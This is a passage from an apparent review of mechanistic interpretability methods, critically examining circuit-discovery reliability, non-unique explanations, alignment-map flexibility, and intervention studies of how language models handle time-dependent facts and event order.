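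The low overlap shows that the original agreement came from the numbering. It doesn't show that the search is unreliable, because the two models were trained differently and may use different heads. Sheng and Fu also searched a single model repeatedly. Groups of connections had an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80 between searches, but random selections of the same size had an overlap of 0.75 to 0.77. An overlap means little without this baseline, and Sheng and Fu ask researchers to report it, along with their rules for scoring, cut-offs and ties.

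### Many explanations of one small network

Even an exhaustive search with no sampling error may not produce a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network so small that they could check every possible circuit. It has two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to do this, such as:

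- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both give the same answers but compute different intermediate results, so an explanation of the network should identify which one the network uses, if either.

The researchers first removed every possible combination of neurons and connections and kept the circuits that still computed XOR without error. There were 85. For each circuit, they then looked for logic gates that matched the activity of its neurons. This is ambiguous even for one neuron. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are false, 0.9 when one is true and 1.8 when both are. If everything above 0.5 counts as "true", the neuron computes "A or B". If the threshold is 1.3, it computes "A and B". The choice affects how one can interpret the neurons in the next layer, so the possibilities multiply. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations:

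$$85 \times 535.8 \approx 45{,}500$$

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that matched its steps under interchange interventions. They tested only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each algorithm. So the interventions did not single out one algorithm or one set of neurons that matched it.

Larger networks made the problem worse. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, probably because the network had less spare capacity. No network had exactly one circuit-based interpretation.

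One reply is that an explanation needn't be unique if it predicts what a network will do and lets people control it. Méloux and colleagues consider this position reasonable, provided that researchers state their purpose. It is less convincing for claims about a head's role, because "this neuron computes OR" and "this neuron computes AND" can't both correctly describe what the neuron contributes.

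Another reply is that the tests were too lenient. Keeping only circuits that give the right answers checks faithfulness but not completeness, which is whether the circuit responds to further damage as the full model does. Hanna and colleagues expect that a circuit with both properties would be "relatively unique". This is plausible, but nobody can test completeness exhaustively in a language model, and Wang and colleagues' circuit failed the hardest version of the test. The tests were also lenient because XOR has only four basic inputs. A task with thousands of varied prompts would exclude many of these explanations, although Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

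### When any algorithm fits any network

Interchange interventions seem to be a stricter test than a faithfulness score, but the researcher has to specify where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. Information is often spread over many neurons, so researchers train an alignment map, which translates a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap one coordinate between two runs, then translate the result back into activations. They usually restrict the map to rotations.

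Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm that solves a task then matches every network that solves it, given some fairly mild conditions. The main ones are that no two inputs produce the same activations in a layer, that every answer is reachable from every layer, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables. Roughly, the construction works like this:

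1. Each input has its own activations, so the map can identify the input from them.
2. The map works out what value the algorithm's variable would have for that input and puts it in one coordinate. The other coordinates keep the rest of the information.
3. The researcher replaces that coordinate with its value from another input.
4. To translate back, the map works out what the algorithm would now answer and chooses activations that make the network give this answer.

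The network passes every test, but the map is what carries out the algorithm. The result resembles an old argument in philosophy that almost any physical system carries out any computation, if "carries out" is defined loosely enough.

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training would find such maps, since a proof that they exist doesn't guarantee it. They used Pythia language models and a simple algorithm for the task with two names. One variable in the algorithm records the order of the names. With a flexible map, the match between algorithm and model was close to perfect, even when the model's weights were random. A model with random weights can't do the task, so the match must have come from the map.

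The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the largest model Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million parameters, the match under linear maps improved roughly as the model did and came close to perfect only after full training. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a still narrower class, linear maps that cannot lengthen a vector and so cannot amplify a faint signal. But a linear map will miss information that a model stores in a nonlinear form, and there is good evidence that some models store information this way, for instance by arranging the days of the week in a circle. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they know of no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be.

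Another restriction concerns location. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement between an algorithm and a network under interventions doesn't show where the network represents each variable. A stricter definition gives each variable its own separate block of the network. This helps when the blocks consist of actual neurons or heads, but not if an unrestricted map can rearrange the coordinates first, since the construction above already gives each variable its own coordinate.

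*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives a different reply. It accepts the theorem, granting that a network implements every such algorithm in a minimal sense, but argues that few of these implementations explain anything. A good explanation should predict what happens on new inputs. If a general ability to recognise sameness explains how a child judges whether two faces have the same expression, the child should also be able to judge whether two arrows are the same. An algorithm that fits the network only through a contrived map gives no reason to expect its predictions to hold on new inputs.

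The experiments support this reply. The flexible map failed when Sutter and colleagues trained it on some names and tested it on others. Ordinary tests had hidden the problem because their training and test sentences shared names. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found a related failure in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. Their simplified versions of transformers' internal representations matched the originals on familiar kinds of input but departed from them on new kinds. A test on new inputs therefore excludes many bad explanations, but it can't distinguish between two explanations that also agree on those inputs.

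Experiments that swap a head's whole output are less prone to this problem because they use no trained map that could contain a lookup table. The researcher still chooses the heads, the positions and the algorithm. The problem is much more serious for experiments that train a direction within a head or a layer until the swap succeeds.

### Statistical tests and known mechanisms

Researchers have responded partly with better statistics. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turned three informal criteria into tests of whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour depends on that circuit in particular, and whether the circuit has unnecessary parts. Six published circuits passed to varying degrees, and those built into a model by hand did best. Méloux and colleagues note that these tests take the circuit as given. A circuit could therefore pass even if a second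 search would have produced a different one, so a convincing report also needs evidence that repeated searches produce similar circuits.

Faithfulness scores can be checked more directly on models with known mechanisms, because researchers can compare the circuit they find with the correct one. Tracr builds such models by compiling programs into transformer weights, but these models are very unlike ordinary ones because they aren't trained and contain little besides the program. InterpBench, a 2024 collection, instead trains transformers to follow a chosen circuit, so their weights are more realistic.

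The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on a shared set of tasks and models. One part tests methods for finding circuits, and the other tests methods for locating an algorithm's variables. The circuit part measures separately how well a circuit performs and how closely it matches the full model, which a single faithfulness score does not distinguish. A circuit that scores 348% would do well on the first measure and badly on the second. In the benchmark's first results, the best methods for finding circuits estimated effects from gradients or learned which connections to keep. Trained alignment maps were best for locating variables. Other researchers have since used bootstrap samples to choose more faithful connections, according to Méloux and colleagues.

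Most of the benchmark's models are ordinary language models whose mechanisms aren't fully known, so for these it has to rely on faithfulness and interchange scores. The resulting ranking is useful for choosing between methods, but it can't settle whether the scores measure the right thing, because a method can lead the ranking just by producing high scores.

Recovering a known mechanism is better evidence that a method works, at least under similar conditions. A method that fails on a tiny transformer with a known program deserves little trust on a large one. Success on the tiny transformer is harder to generalize, because language models have features that small constructed models mostly lack, such as backup heads, several routes to the same fact, and heads that take part in many tasks. Even when a mechanism is completely known, the connections a test should recover depend on the choice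 of ablation, as the program that counts "x"s shows.

A more demanding check for event ordering would use two models built to give identical answers by different means. In one, a head would carry the word "before" or "after" to the end of the question, while in the other, the same head would carry the finished answer. If a method explains both models the same way, it can't support a claim about what that head does in a language model, even if its faithfulness score is high.

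## What have interventions shown about facts that change over time?

The sentence "In 2004, the president of South Korea was" should end with Roh Moo-hyun, or with Lee Myung-bak if the year is changed to 2009. To complete both versions correctly, a model must have stored both names and use the year to choose between them. Such pairs suit experiments on attention heads because the prompts differ only in the year, so any difference in the model's activity must come from the year. Unlike questions about the order of events, these prompts don't require the model to compare two times, because it can retrieve the name associated with the given year.

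### The search for temporal heads

Park and colleagues searched three chat models (Llama 2 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Phi-3 mini 3.8B) for heads that handle changing facts. They built circuits for athletes' teams, presidents, chief executives and defence budgets, with a separate circuit for each fact in 1999, 2004 and 2009. They estimated each connection's importance with the gradient method of Hanna and colleagues, using a prompt about the same fact in a different year as the corrupted prompt. They also built circuits for four kinds of facts that don't change, such as the colour inside a fruit and the number of sides of a shape.

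A head counted as temporal if it appeared in nearly all the circuits for facts that change over time and in none of the other circuits. Llama 2 had two such heads (head 0 in layer 15 and head 3 in layer 18), and the other models had one each.

Appearing in nearly all of 24 circuits is a demanding requirement, but being absent from four is not. The Llama 2 circuits for unchanging facts had 54 components on average, and the model has 1,024 heads. Even if all 54 components were heads, a head chosen at random would be missing from all four circuits about 80% of the time:

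$$\left(1 - \frac{54}{1024}\right)^4 \approx 0.81$$

The changing facts are also about named people, companies and countries, while the unchanging ones are about fruit, shapes, numerals and everyday objects. The selection rule could therefore pick out heads that handle names.

Park and colleagues also replaced the year with a description, such as "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens". The same heads still appeared, though sometimes below the usual threshold of importance. This suggests the heads don't respond only to digits.

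### What the circuit reproduction score measures

To check the circuits, Park and colleagues introduced a circuit reproduction score from 0 to 100. Let $B$ be the full model's average logit difference and $P$ the circuit's. If $B$ is positive and the circuit does at least as well as the model, it scores 100. If it does worse, the score is

$$100 \times s \times \exp\left(-\frac{B - P}{B}\right)$$

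where $s$ is 1 if the circuit still favours the right answer and 0.6 if it favours the wrong one.

The scale gives fairly high scores to circuits that keep little of the logit difference. A circuit that keeps half of it scores 61, and one that keeps almost none still scores about 37. Llama 2's circuits averaged 54.56 for changing facts and 67.33 for unchanging ones, and single circuits with those scores would keep about 39% and 60% of the logit difference. Park and colleagues regard averages above 50 as a sign that the circuits capture how the model recalls facts, but a circuit needs to keep only 31% of the logit difference to score 50.

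Changing facts also scored lower in Qwen (41.44 against 60.39), but they scored higher in Phi-3 (66.85 against 56.25). These figures don't measure what the temporal heads can do alone, because each score covers a whole circuit, including MLPs and many other heads.

### What removing the heads did

Park and colleagues then set the temporal heads' outputs to zero. For changing facts, they measured the probability of the right answer relative to answers that are right in other years.

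| Model | Changing facts, before and after | Share left | Unchanging facts, before and after | General questions (F1), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 29.7% → 25.6% | 86% | 61.8% → 61.7% | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 22.4% → 19.8% | 88% | 62.7% → 62.6% | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3 mini | 35.4% → 26.0% | 73% | 59.8% → 60.6% | 46.8 → 46.2 |

The damage was mostly limited to facts that change over time. The general questions come from TriviaQA, a quiz dataset that often asks about named people and places, so the small losses on them are evidence against the idea that the heads simply handle names.

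However, most of the performance on changing facts survived. The shares in the table somewhat overstate how much knowledge was left, because guessing alone gets some answers right. If a country's GDP was different in each of the 11 years from 1999 to 2009, guessing would be right 9% of the time. Llama 2 scored only 10.4% on GDP before the removal, so there was little knowledge to remove. Self-repair may also have hidden part of what the heads normally contribute.

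Defence budgets account for 94% of Phi-3's large drop. Its score in that category fell from 73.7% to 11.5%, while its average over the other six categories fell only from 29.1% to 28.4%. The original 73.7% is surprising, since the two larger models scored 13.5% and 11.5% on defence budgets and Phi-3 scored only 12.2% on GDP. The format of these figures might explain the result and would be worth checking.

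In Llama 2, the score fell most on the most popular film of each year, from 23.1% to 9.4%. Park and colleagues report circuit scores for only four of the seven categories, and films are not among them, so this may count as a test on new facts. But they don't describe deliberately separating the facts used to choose heads from those used to test them. They also don't report removing random heads from the same layers, so the results don't show how unusual a loss of this size is.

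### Editing an answer through a head

Park and colleagues also used the heads to correct mistakes. In one case, Llama 2 answered that Russia's president in 2009 was Vladimir Putin. To strengthen what one head could copy from the year, they averaged the head's value vectors at the year in prompts that the model answered correctly, such as one about South Korea in 2009. They then added one, three or six times this average at the year in the failing prompt. The model changed its answer to Dmitry Medvedev, who was president at the time.

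They repeated this with every head in the model. The temporal head in layer 18 corrected the most answers, and in Qwen the temporal head also did best. Testing every head gives a much stronger comparison than testing one random set. If the recorded vectors came only from prompts about other countries, the head also can't simply have supplied Medvedev's name.

The experiment doesn't show that the head carries a particular year, because the failing prompt already contained "2009". A stricter test would add the head's value from a 1999 prompt and check whether the answer moves towards Boris Yeltsin. This test would be worth running because Quirke's clock-time head seemed to carry an instruction until a control showed otherwise.

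In Phi-3, the edit had very little effect. Park and colleagues suggest that such a small model needs a more sophisticated method than changing one head. Removing a head had hurt Phi-3 more than the other models, so that damage was a poor guide to whether strengthening the head would help. One possible reason is that a model can depend on a head's output without being able to use more of it. A simpler possibility is that the head hardly mattered for the questions being edited. Removing it lowered Phi-3's score on presidents only from 72.1% to 69.6%, and the failed edits may have concerned presidents, as the Llama 2 example did.

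Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026), in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, found a similar gap between damage and control in MLPs. They used transcoders, which are wider networks trained to reproduce an MLP's output with only a few features active at a time. In Gemma 2 2B, 31 features were active for every year they tested. Reversing these features' activity lowered the F1 score on questions about 2020 from 0.91 to 0.38, while reversing 31 other features lowered it to 0.74.

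When questions asked only for the most recent answer, amplifying about 40 features specific to 2020 to steer the model towards that year raised the score from 0.07 to at most 0.23. The score was 0.35 when the question stated the year. There is weaker evidence that Qwen3-4B needs its equivalents of the 31 shared features. Reversing them lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.40, but reversing the control features lowered it almost as far, to 0.48.

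Govindan and colleagues also applied Park and colleagues' method to Gemma 2 2B and found temporal heads in layers 0, 2 and 7, earlier than in any of the original three models. Heads selected by the same rule may therefore have different functions in different models.

### Two routes from the year to the answer

*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) traces how the year in a prompt reaches the answer, which neither of the previous two studies does. It covers four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Ministral and a DeepSeek model built on Llama 3.1. The prompts had the form "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. The researchers kept only facts for which the model gave correct and different answers for at least two years.

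The first experiments used attention knockouts across nine layers at a time. Stopping the subject ("Cristiano Ronaldo") from attending to the year did the most harm in the early to middle layers, while stopping the last word from attending to the year did harm from the middle layers onwards. Blocking the rest of the relation ("played") did much less harm. The year therefore influences the answer in two ways, through the subject and directly at the last position.

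To find out what information the subject's position carries, researchers copied the residual stream at that position from a prompt with one year into the same prompt with another year. This raised the logit of the first year's answer, lowered that of the second year's answer, and barely changed the logits of other years' answers.

Niwa and colleagues tested whether the copied vector carried only a general signal for the year, the same for every person. They estimated the average difference between the two years from other subjects and added that instead. The copied vector recovered 24% to 38% of the logit difference, while the average difference recovered at most 10%. The subject's position therefore seems to hold something closer to "Ronaldo in 2020" than to "2020".

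### Which heads read the subject

The last position still has to retrieve this information from the subject, and attention heads do that. Niwa and colleagues looked for heads whose attention to the subject depended on the question. For each head, they measured how much its attention to the subject changed when they replaced the relation, for example "played for" with "was attending", and subtracted the change when they replaced the year. If a head's attention went from 0.30 to 0.10 with a new relation and to 0.28 with a new year, its score would be

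$$|0.30 - 0.10| - |0.30 - 0.28| = 0.18$$

They called the top 10% of heads relation-sensitive, and used the reverse of this score to find time-sensitive heads. They then removed only what each chosen head copied from the subject's last token to the end of the prompt. Everything else the head copied stayed in place. The table shows how often the model's top answer changed from right to wrong:

| Heads | Answers that changed |
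|---|---|
| Relation-sensitive | 52–67% |
| Time-sensitive | 2–5% |
| Random, matched by layer and size of contribution | 8–12% |

Niwa and colleagues selected the heads using four fifths of the facts and tested them on the remaining fifth, rotating until they had tested every fact. The random figure is an average over 20 sets. The results are strong evidence that the model depends on the information the relation-sensitive heads read from the subject.

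The result for time-sensitive heads is less informative. Niwa and colleagues matched random heads to the relation-sensitive heads by how much they normally copy from the subject, but matched random heads to the time-sensitive heads only by layer. The time-sensitive heads may copy less than the random ones, which would explain why removing their contribution did even less damage than removing that of random heads.

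The relation-sensitive heads may not be specific to time either. A model also has to use the subject to complete "The capital of France is", so the same removal might impair recall of facts that never change just as much. Niwa and colleagues didn't test this.

### How the direct route works

To test the direct route, Niwa and colleagues measured how what attention carries from the year to the last position differs between two prompts with different years, then added that difference to one of the prompts. This recovered 37% to 49% of the logit difference between the two prompts. When they repeated the experiment with the MLP outputs at the last position held at their original values, so that the MLPs couldn't respond to the new signal, the recovery fell to 1% or less. Attention brings the year to the last position, but the MLPs have to turn it into a preference for one answer.

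The researchers also tested how the routes combine, by letting only the subject, only the last position, or both attend to the year. They measured how far each arrangement increased the right answer's lead over the answer for another year, compared with blocking the year completely. The routes behaved like neither an AND nor an OR, because the separate gains added up to roughly the combined gain:

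$$G_{\text{subject}} + G_{\text{direct}} \approx G_{\text{both}}$$

The sum was within 5% of the combined gain in three models and 7% below it in the DeepSeek model. Together, the two routes accounted for 69% to 90% of the year's total effect, so some of it passes through other positions. Weakening the subject route didn't make the direct route stronger, so this is not self-repair.

The balance also depends on the question. The subject route supplied 64% to 75% of the gain for political positions but only 20% to 46% for sports teams. Results from an experiment that covers only presidents may therefore not hold for other changing facts.

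The subject route also depends on word order. In "The president of South Korea in 2004 was", the year comes after "South Korea", so "South Korea" cannot attend to it. All the prompts put the year first.

### Do these results contradict the temporal-heads account?

Park and colleagues describe temporal heads as "primarily responsible for processing temporal knowledge". That is hard to reconcile with a process in which many heads read the subject and information about the year takes at least two routes, one of which requires the MLPs. Both studies are consistent with the more modest claim that a few heads carry information about the year. The multiple routes might also explain why removing the temporal heads left most of the performance intact.

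The low figure for time-sensitive heads doesn't refute the temporal-heads account, because the experiments differ in three important ways:

- Niwa and colleagues studied newer models, so they didn't test the heads that Park and colleagues had found.
- Park and colleagues selected heads by their estimated effect on the answer, while Niwa and colleagues selected them by changes in their attention to the subject. A head could attend to the subject equally in every year and still copy different information, because the subject's vector changes with the year.
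- Park and colleagues removed each head's entire output. Niwa and colleagues removed only what it copied from the subject to the last position, which would leave a head free to copy the year itself.

The heads that Park and colleagues identified attend strongly to the year. In Llama 2 they are in the middle layers, where the direct route begins, so they may well be part of that route. Researchers could test this by removing only the information these heads copy from the year to the last position, and separately only what they copy from the year to the subject. If only the first removal damages the model's answers, the heads belong to the direct route.

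### What year does a model take it to be?

The answers to some questions, such as who the president is now, depend on a year that the prompt doesn't mention. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measures which year a model treats as current in two ways: by asking it directly, and by checking which verb it predicts after a phrase such as "In 1960 there". A model should prefer "was" for past years and "is" or "will" for later ones, so its implied current year is the first year for which it stops preferring the past tense.

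After the models were trained to follow instructions, both methods gave a year within one year of the end of the training data. One possible explanation is that the model stores a single year and uses it for both tasks.

Van Adrichem and colleagues switched off attention or MLP outputs in OLMo 2 7B at single tokens, five layers at a time. For the verb task, the year's tokens mattered most in early layers and the final token mattered most in later ones. For direct questions, the important tokens and layers changed with the wording. The first token was often the most influential, even when it had nothing to do with time.

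This difference comes partly from the prompts, because the verb prompt contains a year, while a direct question requires the model to supply one. Many heads attend to the first token by default, so switching off activity there may disrupt the model generally.

Attempts to change the year give clearer evidence that the two tasks work differently. These results are for OLMo 2 1B:

| Method | Year given when asked | Year implied by verbs |
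|---|---|---|
| Stating a new year in the prompt, after training with such prompts | Correct for 94.6% of 351 target years | Correct for 1.7% |
| Fine-tuning on text with shifted years | Within one year of all eight targets | Correct for one target, within three years for three |
| Editing the weights to change the stated year | Correct for all eight | Stayed between 2020 and 2023 |
| Editing the weights to change verb tense | Stayed at 2022 or 2023 | Within six years of all eight |

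No method reliably changed both the model's verbs and the year it gave when asked. Fine-tuning came close for 2029 and 2041, but not for more distant years. Prompting larger models didn't reliably change both either. The best result for verbs was 53.3%, from Qwen3.5-27B, which always gave the new year when asked. After the verb edit, the model still gave the old year when asked, so a researcher who tested the edit only on verbs could easily conclude, wrongly, that it had changed the model's representation of the current year.

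The researchers also found a single direction at the year's last token that controls verb tense. Swapping its value between prompts changed the tense as expected, while swapping a random direction had no effect. In the early layers, however, the swap also worked when the replacement value came from a four-digit number in a sum, such as the 1789 in "999 - 1 + 1789 is". The direction seems to carry the size of a number in those layers and to become more specific to dates only in later ones.

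### How well each study supports its claims

The studies differ most in whether they compared the chosen components with other components and whether they tested the chosen ones on new examples. The table shows how well each study's main claim meets four standards. In the last column, "yes" means the researchers tested the components on examples they had not used to find them.

| Study | Necessity | Sufficiency | Specificity | Held-out test |
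|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Partial, since 73–88% of the score survives removal | Untested for the heads alone | Good across tasks, but no random heads for removal | None described |
| Govindan and colleagues | Strong in Gemma 2 2B | Weak, since steering recovers only part of the effect | Clear in Gemma 2 2B but not in Qwen3-4B | Yes |
| Niwa and colleagues | Strong for what relation-sensitive heads read from the subject | The two routes give 69–90% of the year's effect, but no test of the heads alone | Good against matched random heads, untested on unchanging facts | Yes |
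| van Adrichem and colleagues | Shown for groups of layers, not for single heads | One direction is enough to change verb tense | Random directions fail, but ordinary numbers work in early layers | Yes |

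## What have interventions shown about judging the order of events?

To answer "Is event A before event B?", a model must work out which event came first and then match that order to the wording of the question, and either step can go wrong. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025), Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 did about as well as guessing when asked whether one historical event happened before another, although language models can often date such events. In *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?* (2023), Qiu, Zhao and colleagues tested older models on short narratives and found incoherent behaviour, such as placing one event both before and after another, in at least 27% of predictions.

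Prompting can reduce such contradictions without changing the model. In *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models*, Kim and Hwang (2025) generated altered versions of each question and required the answers to be consistent with one another. A gain in consistency therefore doesn't show that any particular part of a model is responsible.

### Heads that attend to time words

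Yang and colleagues studied contradictions in models' answers when "before" becomes "after" in an otherwise identical question. They used path patching to find a small group of heads that affect the answer. Some attend to time words and others to delimiters, the marks that divide up a prompt. The researchers then tested their account with interventions ranging from ablating heads to modulating their attention. Because the modulation improved the answers, they concluded that their account "faithfully captures the internal logic of temporal ordering".

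The two attention patterns allow different explanations. In the question, the word "before" precedes event B, and a position can draw only on earlier text, so the vector at "before" is unlikely to contain a finished comparison of the two events. A head that attends to "before" could carry the time word, perhaps with information about event A. The question mark comes after both events, so its vector may already contain the answer. If stronger attention to the question mark improves the answers, the head may only be passing on a comparison that other components have made.

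Where a head attends or what its output contains can also be a poor guide to what the model uses. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) examined how models represent temporal horizon, roughly how far ahead a text looks. The heads that best encoded the horizon were almost entirely different from those the model used for it, and MLPs carried most of the signal.

### Separating the heads from the emphasis

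The improvement has a rival explanation. Extra attention to "before" might help through almost any head, simply because it gives the word more influence on the rest of the model. It is also possible that the chosen heads respond well to any change in their attention. Two control experiments would separate these explanations:

| Experiment | The chosen heads carry the time word | Emphasising the word helps by any route | Any change to the chosen heads helps |
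|---|---|---|---|
| More attention to the time word through the chosen heads | Answers improve | Answers improve | Answers improve |
| More attention to the time word through other heads | Little change | Answers improve | Little change |
| More attention to other words through the chosen heads | Little change | Little change | Answers improve |

All three explanations predict the improvement in the first row, so the first experiment can't decide between them.

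The comparison with other heads is fair only if the adjustment moves a similar amount of attention in both. Suppose a chosen head gives "before" a weight of 0.20 and a control head gives it 0.01. Tripling both and rescaling produces weights of about 0.43 and 0.03. The control head has barely changed, so its failure to improve the answers would show very little. Researchers could instead raise the weight on "before" to the same value in both heads, and choose control heads from the same layers.

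Paired questions would show what kind of mistake the adjustment corrects. A model that gives the same answer to "Is A before B?" and "Is A after B?" is right exactly once, so accuracy over many pairs is

$$\text{accuracy} = p_{\text{both right}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_{\text{contradictory}}$$

The same gain in accuracy can come from two different changes, as in this invented example:

| | Both right | Contradictory | Both wrong | Accuracy |
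|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the adjustment | 50% | 40% | 10% | 70% |
| The model uses the time word better | 70% | 20% | 10% | 80% |
| The model knows the order of events better | 60% | 40% | 0% | 80% |

If the heads carry information about the time word, strengthening them should mainly reduce contradictions. Pairs in which both answers are wrong suggest that the model has the events in the wrong order, and strengthening the information about the time word wouldn't correct that.

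Several of the same researchers had already built a stricter set of questions for video models. *Understanding Temporal Logic Consistency in Video-Language Models through Cross-Modal Attention Discriminability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses eight questions for each pair of events, worded with "earlier than", "later than", "before" and "after", and the answer to half of them is "Yes". The extra wordings would also test whether heads found with "before" and "after" have the same function for "earlier than".

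### The order of events and the wording of the question

To find where a model represents the order of events, researchers have to change the events and keep the wording of the question fixed, because changing "before" to "after" while keeping the events fixed shows only where the model processes the wording. *On Temporal Binding in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of recordings that contain the same two sounds in opposite orders. Both recordings come with the same question, which asks whether one sound occurs before or after the other.

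The researchers copied parts of the residual stream from the run on one recording into the run on the other. Copying the activations at the names of the events shifted the answer towards the order in the recording they came from, while copying those at the words "before or after" had almost no effect.

This result is consistent with the account of heads that attend to time words, because both recordings came with the same question, so the copied activations could not reflect a difference in wording. But it suggests that heads carrying only a time word would be at most half of the mechanism. The model must also retrieve the order of events, and in these audio models the event names are involved in that.

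### A time code for a whole novel

The best-supported claim about a single head and temporal order comes from *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, by Pink, Vo and colleagues. They gave the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models the full text of *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*. The prompt then repeated two 50-word passages from the novel, and the model had to decide which appeared first.

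Both models did better when the passages were further apart, reaching at least 70% accuracy for the most distant ones. People who had recently read the book showed the same pattern. Shuffling the novel in blocks of four sentences didn't significantly change the models' performance, so they weren't relying mainly on the plot.

Pink and colleagues then looked for a time code, a direction in a head's activations along which passages line up in the order of the text. To find candidates, they gave the models 60,000 random English nouns, divided into 50-word passages. For each head, they took the direction along which its activations varied most from passage to passage. They tested these directions, unchanged, on a parliamentary transcript and four shuffled versions of the novel.

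A head could show a time code when a passage reappears only because an earlier layer supplied it. The researchers therefore also required the same direction to order the value vectors that the head stored when the model first read the text. One head in each model clearly stood out. In the smaller model, this head gave 64% of its attention to the place where the repeated passage first appeared. It seems to find the passage and retrieve a record of when the model read it.

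To test whether the models use this record, the researchers changed only the part of the head's output $o$ that lies along the time direction $w$:

$$\tilde{o} = o + (\alpha - 1)\langle o, w\rangle\, w$$

Suppose the two passages have values of 2 and 5 along $w$. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 makes both values 0, so the code no longer distinguishes the passages. Setting $\alpha$ to 1.75 makes the values 3.5 and 8.75, which widens the gap from 3 to 5.25.

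Removing the time direction lowered accuracy by 10% to 15%, to near chance. Pink and colleagues removed it only during the repeated passages, so the model had read the novel normally. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they repeated the test with every head's own time direction and found that only this head was necessary for high accuracy. In the larger model, they compared it with 179 others, including 160 chosen at random. Removing the directions of some other heads improved that model's answers.

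Amplifying the direction in the smaller model raised accuracy by up to 9%, with random directions as a control. As with the heads for spatial relations, amplification should help mainly when the signal already points toward the correct answer.

### Why it helps to fit the code on another text

A direction fitted on the novel itself might have depended on the plot. A detective novel moves from a crime to an investigation and a solution, so a head that responds to words about solving crimes would appear to track time. Random nouns have no plot, so a direction that orders them must depend on something closer to position. If the same direction also orders passages from a parliamentary debate, it probably doesn't depend on the subject of the novel or the debate.

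Testing on new text also helps rule out coincidences. With hundreds of heads and many possible directions in each, some directions will match the order of events in any one text by chance, but those matches should fail on a different text.

The researchers also fitted the direction without using the model's answers, unlike the trained directions in the experiments on interpretability illusions. They found it from how activations varied, and only then tested whether removing it did any harm. The damage they saw confirmed a prediction that could have failed.

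The separation wasn't complete, because shuffled versions of the novel helped identify the head. But these versions contained the same sentences in a different order, so a direction that followed the original story would have done badly on them.

Pink and colleagues also checked whether the code simply reflects the model's built-in system for marking positions. When they disabled that system, the head still carried a time code. A version of the model with random weights showed little sign of one, so training seems to produce the code.

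Smaller experiments suggest that other models have similar heads. With a much shorter text, removing the leading head lowered accuracy from 60% to 50% in Mistral 7B and from 65% to 60% in Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers also asked the smaller Llama model to put four passages in order, scoring the result from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect order. Removing the head lowered the score from 0.31 to 0.11 for a 25,000-word text, but only from 0.63 to 0.54 for a 500-word text. Other components probably contribute more over short distances, which is a reason to doubt that the same head explains how a model orders two events in a short prompt.

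The code also records when the model read about an event, which can differ from when the event happened. If a late chapter describes an event from before the first chapter, the code would place it late. The experiments don't show how later components compare the two values. Swapping the passages' values along $w$ would test this part of the account more directly, since the model's answer should then reverse.

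### Repeating a list in order

A model can repeat a list in order by copying whatever followed the current item, which requires less than judging which of two items came first. Induction heads could plausibly do this copying. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, tested these heads in four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model 500 words in random order, repeated a word from the middle, and measured how strongly the model predicted the word that had originally followed it.

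Most of the models preferred that word, and removing the 100 heads with the highest induction scores greatly reduced the preference. In instruction-tuned Qwen2.5, the word's probability was 0.0042 with one induction head removed and 0.0002 with 100 removed. Even 0.0042 is small, about twice the 0.002 that each of the 500 words would get if the probability were spread evenly.

Removing 100 random heads increased the preference in seven of the eight models, which helps to rule out general damage as the explanation. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some of the other heads normally weaken the tendency to continue the list. They excluded the 300 heads with the highest induction scores from the random sets, but didn't describe matching the sets by layer.

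They also tested Llama and Qwen on a more practical task, repeating a list of 14 letters after seeing examples. Removing induction heads again hurt performance more than removing random heads. *Beyond Semantics* (2026), a companion paper, reports a similar loss of serial recall, and comparable damage in state-space models, a different type of network, after a small share of their channels was removed. These results support a role for induction heads in recalling items in sequence, but a head can copy the next item without representing that one item came before another.

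### Changing attention in audio models

Experiments on audio models show that counting only the mistakes an intervention corrects can be misleading. In *A Closer Look at Failure Modes in Temporal Understanding*, Kulkarni, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) asked models which of four sounds started first, ended last or lasted longest. They scaled the attention scores for the audio, either concentrating attention on fewer moments or spreading it more evenly.

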